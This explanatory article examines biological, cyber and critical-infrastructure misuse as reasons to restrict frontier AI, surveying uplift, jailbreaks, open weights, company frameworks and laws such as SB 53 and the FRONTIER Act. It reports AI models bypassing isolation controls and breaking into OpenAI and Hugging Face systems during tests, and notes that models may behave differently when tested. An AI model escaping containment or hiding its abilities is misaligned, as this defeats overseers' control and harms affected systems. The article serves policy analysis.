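# Biological, cyber and critical-infrastructure misuse as grounds for restricting frontier AI

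## What do misuse, uplift and restriction mean here?

General-purpose AI models write software, answer questions about virology and operate computers for users, some of whom mean harm. The case for limiting the strongest models rests mainly on three dangers: biological attacks, break-ins to computer networks, and the disabling of critical infrastructure, meaning power, water, hospitals and other essential services. Companies and governments have based testing rules, access limits and release decisions on these fears. Whether the fears justify the limits depends on several questions that public debate tends to conflate, and on what a few loosely used terms mean.

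### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can lose this label without changing, because newer models can surpass it.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a model. Having a chatbot write a letter in a bank's name in order to empty a pensioner's account is misuse, but following its mistaken advice about a tax form is not. Definitions vary in scope. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, counts only severe, large-scale catastrophes in its brief on biology, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science for governments, also includes scams, blackmail and manipulation.

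Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the other tools available. If one group of novices bakes a wedding cake using the internet, and another uses the internet and a chatbot, the uplift is the difference in how well the cakes turn out. Uplift studies make the same comparison on tasks that matter for security. The result depends on which tools the comparison group may use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, defines its biological threshold relative to the tools available in 2021. A new model can therefore count as dangerous even if it helps no more than last year's model did.

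Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools and other models. A model may give a novice a lot of uplift compared with a search engine and still add little marginal risk if an equally good model is already free to download. However, Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even when each looks acceptable compared with the one before.

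Dual use means useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A list of software flaws can help a defender fix them or an attacker exploit them. In biology, the knowledge that helps a model assist with vaccines could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. This is why developers find it hard to remove a model's dangerous capabilities without losing useful ones.

A safeguard is any measure that makes a model harder to misuse, such as a trained refusal or an identity check. A jailbreak is a way of getting help that the safeguards should block. If a chatbot refuses to teach a teenager lock-picking, and the teenager then asks for a scene in a novel where the hero picks a lock, that request is an attempted jailbreak. In late 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of skilled people at about half when they had ten attempts.

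An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run and alter it. The developer cannot choose who uses the model, stop users from removing its safeguards, or recall the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, add that a would-be attacker need not know how to remove safeguards. One professional team can strip them and republish the altered model for ordinary users. Tse, Galeev and colleagues expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because the largest open-weight models still take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain.

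### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse involves a person who intends harm, whereas in loss of control a model acts against its operators' wishes. In the extreme scenario that Bengio and colleagues define, nobody has a clear way of regaining control. OpenAI relies on refusals that withstand jailbreaks, monitoring, and vetting who gets access to defend against malicious users. It relies on tests of the model's conduct, close oversight, and systems that leave the model no way to do damage to defend against a misaligned model, one whose behaviour departs from what people intend. Checking users' identities does not stop a model from misbehaving inside the developer's own test environment.

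People nonetheless cite the two together, and they had good reason to after an incident in the summer of 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the safeguards to see the models' full ability, but that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI cited the incident in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, alongside early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might reach the company's highest level of cyber capability.

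A model that can break into a stranger's network for a criminal may also be able to break out of its developer's test environment. OpenAI's 2025 framework already accounted for this. It requires safeguards against misuse when a model reaches "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, but not biology, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before the company uses the model internally on a large scale.

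The risks also share some remedies, such as testing before release and guarding the weights against theft, so policy proposals tend to bundle them. The *Advanced AI Framework* from Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, covers four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Bundling makes sense as policy, but it makes it easier to mistake evidence for one risk as evidence for another. The Hugging Face break-in is strong evidence that models can attack real systems. It is almost no evidence of how many criminals could get such a model to work for them, since no criminal took part and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards.

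### The argument for restriction

The case for restricting frontier models because of misuse needs five things to be true together:

1. The model has a dangerous ability.
2. An ill-intentioned person can reach that ability.
3. The help makes a real difference to what the person can do.
4. The harm would be very large.
5. Restriction would prevent the harm at an acceptable cost.

Any one of these can fail while the other four hold, and the sections that follow test them against the evidence.

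It is sometimes fairly clear what a model can do. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Often a model's abilities are harder to establish, because test scores are a poor guide to performance in practice and can overstate or understate it. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed.

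A capable model poses a misuse risk only if the wrong people can use it. The risk is small, however capable the model is, if it stays on its developer's servers behind working safeguards and only trustworthy people use it. Jailbreaks get around those safeguards, and publishing the weights lets anyone remove them. Stealing the weights would let the thief do the same.

Uplift and marginal risk concern whether a model's help makes a difference, which depends partly on obstacles the model cannot remove, such as the lack of a laboratory. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a procedure for assessing this in open-weight models. The assessor specifies the threat, assesses the existing risk and defences, and only then estimates what the release adds, how hard it would be to defend against, and how uncertain the estimate is. They found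 the added risk low for automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. The cyber finding describes the models of early 2024 and is now out of date, but the added risk still varies by type of misuse, and evidence about one type does not carry over to another.

OpenAI sets its threshold for harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Almost all criminal use of chatbots falls far below that. Preparation can also reduce the harm without changing the model, for instance when a hospital restores its records from offline backups or a health service has vaccines in store.

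The last link fails if attackers move to another model, or if the restriction hinders more defenders and researchers than attackers. OpenAI's own rules account for the first possibility. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided it says so publicly, the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and it remains more protective than the rival.

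People easily overrate long chains of argument. Someone who gives each of the five links an 80 per cent chance of holding, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument only about 33 per cent. If the chain ends in a pandemic, that chance, or a far smaller one, can still justify considerable cost and inconvenience. Much of the disagreement seems to be over whether to act on such odds. Sceptics want evidence for each link before accepting a restriction, while supporters reply that the harm may have happened by the time the evidence arrives. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait.

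### Kinds of restriction, from mild to severe

The mildest restrictions let everyone use a model but block particular answers. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that further training can undo refusals, that a user can spread a request over innocent-looking steps or several accounts, and that filters can block legitimate science. Developers can also filter dangerous information out of the training data. Tse and colleagues rate this among the most durable defences for open-weight models, because nobody can reactivate something a model never learned, although a user may still supply the missing information.

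Some restrictions depend on who the user is. Under managed access, a company offers a model's riskier abilities only to users whose identity it has verified. A cruder version blocks users in countries under sanctions, but anyone with software that disguises their location can get around it.

In a staged release, a developer first gives a small group access to a model, then widens access as confidence grows. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way. Vetted security partners examined the model in controlled settings, broader access followed, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

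The next kind of restriction is compulsory testing before release. Quartz (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, which already face binding safety rules. But a law can require a model to be tested without requiring it to pass, as the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out in its markup of one proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under that proposal, the US government's AI testing centre must evaluate each frontier model but cannot stop its release, and the developer may release the model if the centre misses its deadline.

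A government power to block closes that gap, and Amodei argues for a power of this kind in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The options Anthropic lays out include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects a violation, and in extreme cases limits on models already in use. Anthropic also suggests checks on the agency that holds the power, such as requiring it to go to court for each remedy or barring it from acting on its own opinion of the risk.

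Under export control, a government forbids companies to supply a product abroad, or to foreign customers, without its permission. This is a less precise form of restriction because it sorts users by country or nationality, which is at best a rough guide to intent. An export order of June 2026 applied this kind of control to leading AI models.

Limits on publishing weights may rule out an open-weight developer's product, but they do not affect a company that never publishes weights. They also disadvantage users who run models on their own machines to keep medical or legal data private, or who adapt them to languages that large companies neglect. Tse and colleagues, who have every reason to value openness, still recommend suspending release when a model crosses a red line, because nobody can reverse a release.

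Limits on training are the most severe because they keep an ability from being developed at all, along with any good it might have done. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of any model at its "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A month later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such frontier run. The August pauses were voluntary, and a standing legal limit on training would be a much bigger step.

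### Why these risks and not fraud or disinformation

If misuses of AI were ranked by the harm recorded so far, fraud might well come first. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images as well documented, whereas concern about biological weapons rests mostly on what models can do in tests.

Scale is the main reason for the different treatment. Fraud harms its victims one at a time, and banks and courts can sometimes repair the damage, whereas an engineered pathogen could kill millions. Infrastructure matters for the same reason, since hacking it could cause a disaster. OpenAI and Anthropic do not list it as a separate category, but OpenAI includes the hacking of industrial systems among the dangers of its Critical cyber level.

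These risks also fit what governments already do. States have long treated weapons and attacks on essential services as matters of national security, and they have agencies, secret intelligence and legal powers to deal with them. Disinformation, by contrast, raises disputes about political speech, where many governments have less power to act and there is less agreement on what the harm is.

These risks are also easier to test. An evaluator can put a model on a simulated network and see whether it gets in. Researchers can measure persuasion too, and experiments have found AI-written text as effective as human writing at changing people's beliefs, but nobody has a good way to turn that result into an estimate of deaths or damage. OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to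 remedy. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from its framework for failing to meet these criteria, and said the problem needed society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected, and Tse and colleagues keep large-scale persuasion among their red lines, alongside biology and cyber offence. The choice of risks is therefore partly a judgement about what regulators can handle. It is easier to write rules about risks that can be readily tested, but they are not necessarily larger than the others.

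## Which laws and proposals rest on these three risks?

Hacking appears in almost every law and bill that singles out frontier models, and biological weapons appear in most. Attacks on infrastructure are less prominent. Drafters usually treat them as one thing a hacker might do, and several leave them out of the legal definitions.

### The first attempts

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set the pattern for later rules, required developers to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including how they guarded its weights and how it had done in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genomes, the threshold was 10²³. The order was aimed at models that might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human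 control. It gave nobody the power to stop a release. Most of it applied to government agencies rather than companies, according to AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a public database of AI rules. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Four senators proposed a more ambitious plan in 2024, which Congress never enacted. Under the plan, which Sen. Reed's office announced in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the federal government would oversee the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats.

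California's legislature came closer with SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Its "critical harms" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

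Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This objection is strongest in biology, where some of the relevant tools are small models trained on genetic or protein data. The 2023 order had tried to cover such models with its lower reporting threshold.

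### What the states require

California's second attempt, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It kept most of the fears behind SB 1047 and dropped the ban on release. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

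- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition treats biology and hacking differently. It clearly covers a terrorist who makes a pathogen with a chatbot's expert advice, but probably not a gang that directs a model step by step as it hacks a power company, because a cyberattack counts only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The cyber part of SB 53 is therefore closer to a rule about loss of control over models than to one about misuse. The definition does not mention infrastructure.

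Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation but cannot halt a release. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did.

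New York and Illinois followed California. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to replace that version with one close to California's law, though it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* describes all three state laws, including Illinois's SB 315, as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. But transparency requirements alone don't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model if it is willing to disclose the danger and accept the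 criticism.

The states' experience fits what *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found across state bills. The most demanding bills failed to gain traction, and those that mirror industry practice became law.

### The EU's longer list

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

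The Act describes systemic risk broadly. Developers work from the list in the Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. The Code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It includes attacks on critical infrastructure as an example of cyber offence. Manipulation is the only one of the four that American drafters have mostly left out. Companies that sign the Code promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

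Developers do not need a licence to launch a model in the EU, but since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall one. Since then it has also been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the American state laws contains comparable powers.

### The executive order of June 2026

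Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 rests on cyber risk. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists its aims as strengthening cybersecurity, protecting critical infrastructure and keeping the United States ahead in AI. The order gives infrastructure more prominence than the state laws do, but mainly as something to defend.

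The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers may then volunteer covered models for government review. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the government gets access up to 30 days before other trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

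The order also creates a clearinghouse for the same agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, according to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini. The clearinghouse is meant to ensure that defenders can repair flaws first, on the assumption that models will find them whatever the government does.

None of this gives the government power to stop a release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements. The order's opening section, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. Still, Ropes & Gray's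 *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) rightly points out that the order sets up a lot of machinery for a voluntary review. A later president or Congress could make that review compulsory without having to design a new one.

A model's biological capabilities do not affect whether the order covers it. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but was poor at hacking, would not reach the threshold. This gap may matter little for general-purpose models, since the best of them tend to be good at both, but it matters more for specialised biological models. The administration has addressed biological risk elsewhere, mainly by focusing on laboratories and suppliers. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed requiring institutions with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

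Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the review is. The benchmarks are secret, and the White House at first gave only an outline of the framework, and only to a handful of companies, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published before the November elections. Civil society groups wrote to demand the details, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for them. There is a case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could train models to do well or badly on them, but the case for keeping the rules of the process secret is weaker.

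### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) says the bill could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies almost all of the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the single-incident requirement. However, it adds "cyber weapon" to the clause on helping to make weapons, so an attack can count even if a person directs every step. This closes much of the gap in SB 53's coverage of cyber misuse.

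The bill also has a version of marginal risk that excludes information publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but apparently not a rival's chatbot, to show that its model adds nothing. This is stricter than OpenAI's rule, under which a rival's release can justify weaker safeguards.

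Duties increase with the developer's revenue and AI spending. Anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must publish a report on it and disclose critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. A "very large" one, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must let a licensed outside body continuously assess its safeguards. Because the upper tiers require revenue, a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing stays in the bottom tier regardless of its model's capabilities.

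The bill's strongest power is the emergency order. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, explains how it works. If a licensed assessor concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and requires written findings, and the Secretary must make new findings to renew it. The developer can demand a hearing at which the government must justify the order, and can then go to court. Defying an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully is a crime.

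This power to block a model does not cover serious dangers that are not yet "present or impending". In less urgent cases, the assessor asks whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed unit for measuring either, and a company can always describe large benefits. The bill would also make the emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. Developers may well find that attractive after the export order of June 2026.

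The Under Secretary of Commerce who would run the scheme could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so dangerous models may fall below the threshold over time. The definition of a foundation model also requires broad training data and general-purpose output, which seems to exclude specialised biological models.

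### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act set the same casualty and damage thresholds, and Anthropic recommends a definition in line with SB 53's. Both thresholds are far below OpenAI's, which start at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The difference hardly matters for an engineered pathogen, since an outbreak that began to spread would soon pass even OpenAI's thresholds.

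The words "single incident" matter a great deal for hacking. If criminals used one model to extort $10 million from each of 300 hospitals and firms, the total would be $3 billion. But if each attack is a separate incident, none comes close to the threshold unless it kills enough patients. SB 1047, the vetoed bill, had counted a "series" of cyberattacks. The definition also poses a problem for infrastructure, because much of the cost of a blackout is lost trade and production, which a court might not regard as damage to property.

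*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the FRONTIER Act would let the government see a lot but act only on large events. This is a little too harsh, because the bill covers foreseeable risks and officials could act before anyone died. But the post is right about scale, since these definitions exclude the many smaller crimes that make up most of the recorded damage. A defender of the threshold could answer that ordinary criminal law already covers extortion, and that a lower figure would make a law meant for catastrophes far too broad.

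The numbers also specify only how severe the harm must be. The required likelihood depends on the words "foreseeable and material", which two honest experts could easily apply differently to the same model.

### Other federal proposals

The Senate was working on a separate bill in September 2026. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce it as early as the following week. A few days later, Stan (2026) described a draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

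Anthropic produced a draft bill in October 2026, after setting out the main choices in its June framework. The framework would cover models above 10²⁵ computing operations from companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. Anthropic accepts that a capability test may eventually have to replace the computing threshold. An agency could act if a risk assessment or an outside evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe with the safeguards on. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the framework would not require the danger to be imminent. Anthropic also opposes overriding state laws unless the federal regime is at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

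Dario Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its outline includes compulsory risk assessments, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. It would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period mainly addresses the possibility that AI research will accelerate too quickly for anyone to check, rather than misuse by terrorists or criminals.

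The strictest of these proposals is the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, by Hamza Chaudhry, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, released on 4 December 2026. It would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy dangerous systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Its summary distinguishes degrees of certainty, stating that AI "can" enable cyberattacks and "could" help build chemical and biological weapons. The claim that AI "consistently" evades human control is less carefully worded.

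| Text | Risks named | Threshold | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 (revoked) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; evading control | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for biological-sequence models | Compulsory reporting |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | The same weapons; cyberattack on infrastructure; crimes by a model | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million training cost | Ban on releases that pose unreasonable risk |
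| SB 53, 2025 | The same weapons; cyberattack or serious crime by a model; evading control | 10²⁶ operations; over 50 casualties or $1 billion | Fines |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The same weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; manipulation | 10²⁵ operations | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Cyberattack, including on infrastructure | Classified cyber benchmarks | None; voluntary review |
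| FRONTIER Act, House of Representatives | As SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons | As SB 53, with higher tiers by revenue and spending | Suspension for up to 90 days, renewable |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Biological weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; automated research | 10²⁵ operations, plus revenue or spending | Options include a ban on further releases |
| Future of Life Institute's AI Threat Prevention Act | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons; evading control | Systems with these abilities | Outright ban |

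### Company policies and the growing place of loss of control

Companies were using these categories before most of the laws existed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver and G42. One common element is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new safeguards. Meta's policy covers cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. The version of Anthropic's policy in the comparison had formal thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research but not for hacking. Anthropic now ranks hacking among its four main risks.

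State law has brought these promises closer to obligations. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its thresholds and follow its own framework, but lets the company choose those thresholds. A company that sets a high threshold therefore currently has less to comply with than a more cautious rival. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

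Laws and company frameworks borrow from each other. METR has also published a template, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), that developers can adapt to the EU's Code and SB 53, but METR warns that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. The dozen companies and several legislatures that list the same dangers have to a large extent copied one another rather than reached the same conclusion independently. The blueprint that OpenAI published on the day of Trump's order lists much the same dangers: cyber offence, biological misuse, autonomy and alignment.

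Loss of control has been on the list of risks since Biden's order, but until 2026 drafters did less with it than with the other risks. SB 53 treats loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified on that ground. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, dropped the requirement of actual harm but left out models that deceive their developers. The FRONTIER Act covers both loss of control without actual harm and models that deceive their developers. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that after the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed to add rules on containing models.

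A law against misuse by customers can start to apply when a company offers them a model, or when someone might steal it. A law meant to stop models escaping from test environments has to apply earlier, because an escaped model can do damage before it has any customers. That is why the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders extend to development and internal use, and why Amodei wants a power over training itself.

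## What makes a biological attack hard, and what could AI change?

Few people have attempted a biological attack, and fewer have succeeded. Laws and company policies that single out biological weapons rest on the assumption that a capable model could change this. Whether that is true depends on what stopped people in the past and how much of what they lacked can come from a model.

### The obstacles

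An attacker first needs a workable plan, including a choice of pathogen. They then need materials and equipment, the laboratory skill to make the pathogen, and the means to produce enough of it in a usable form. Finally, they have to release it, after months in which suppliers, neighbours or the police might have noticed something.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research group GovAI, Righetti (2025) rates two of these steps as hard: picking a pathogen that would really spread, and the laboratory work. Righetti rates getting materials as a medium obstacle and acknowledges that the evidence on the two hard steps is limited. The experts interviewed for the report mostly rejected the idea of a single decisive obstacle. They compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with its own holes, so removing one slice raises the risk but doesn't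 make an attack certain to work.

The obstacles also depend on the weapon. Anthrax does not pass readily from person to person, so anyone who wants to kill thousands with it must make and disperse a lot of it. A contagious virus can spread by itself, which makes production less of a problem, but the attacker cannot be sure that it will. Righetti guesses that about one release in five would cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths.

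### What stopped earlier programmes

The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times to make biological agents such as anthrax and failed, despite having money and members with graduate degrees to lead the work. Righetti cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. It turned instead to the nerve agent sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

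Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, offers an explanation that fits both Aum and several governments. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that expertise with one agent transfers poorly to another, so a group that fails with one and switches to a second, hoping it will be easier, has to start again. Secrecy also hinders learning, because a covert programme has to organise itself to avoid detection, and the prospect of a police visit or an inspection can lead it to move equipment or destroy its stocks.

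The Soviet Union struggled to produce biological weapons even though it had little reason to fear the police and spent about $35 billion by one estimate, compared with $700 million for the American programme and $80 million for Iraq's. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not make it until scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site then took another three years. Production took five years to achieve, and the result differed from the original. Veterans of the American programme told her that they had needed about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough to use them as weapons.

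The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI's suspect, Bruce Ivins, was a senior researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the skill, the equipment and access to the pathogen, and would have had little use for a chatbot. The usual defences also work badly against insiders, because they are designed to keep outsiders away from materials and know-how that insiders handle at work.

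These cases show that well-funded people who wanted to succeed have failed for lack of skill and organisation. But there are only a handful of cases, and most involve agents that had to survive storage and dispersal. They are weaker evidence about a small group that wants to make one contagious virus once. The rarity of attacks doesn't establish how hard they are either, because people may seldom try either because it is hard or because guns and explosives are easier to get, and the record would look much the same.

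### Can a model teach laboratory skill?

Much of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. If making a pathogen depends on this skill, even excellent instructions from a model may not help much.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in a RAND think tank paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for a 2011 attack without formal training, and to scientists' efforts to document in words how they construct pathogens. They use such cases to list "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, that a language model can describe. They then questioned three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that all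 three could accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

The Norwegian case is weaker evidence than it looks, because it involved explosives, and chemicals, unlike organisms, do not die or mutate when someone handles them badly. It was also picked because it succeeded, and nobody knows how many similar people gave up. The dialogues are better evidence, and they make it hard to argue that good instructions are still scarce. But Brent and McKelvey assessed only the models' answers, which cannot show whether an untrained person would have got the same result in a lab.

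Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks knowledge is the main barrier, although opponents of this view are sometimes summarised as saying it never was. She does not think written information or technology is the main barrier, because most of the knowledge that matters cannot be written down. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) treat information as one of several requirements, along with trained people, materials and a laboratory, and cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They found no good evidence that the models of the time added meaningfully to what the internet offered, but wrote that dismissing the risk from future models would be irresponsible.

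Their verdict on the models is out of date, since they reviewed studies of systems as old as GPT-4 and Claude 3. Their criticism that researchers test biological knowledge and then draw conclusions about attacks holds up much better, and it can also be made of Brent and McKelvey's evidence.

What a model can teach depends on the kind of tacit knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes three kinds. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, like the feel of a pipette, and a model may be of little help with it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of unpublished tricks that anyone who knows them could explain, and a model could pass those on. "Communal" knowledge comes from combining several fields, and a model that has read widely in all of them could help with that too.

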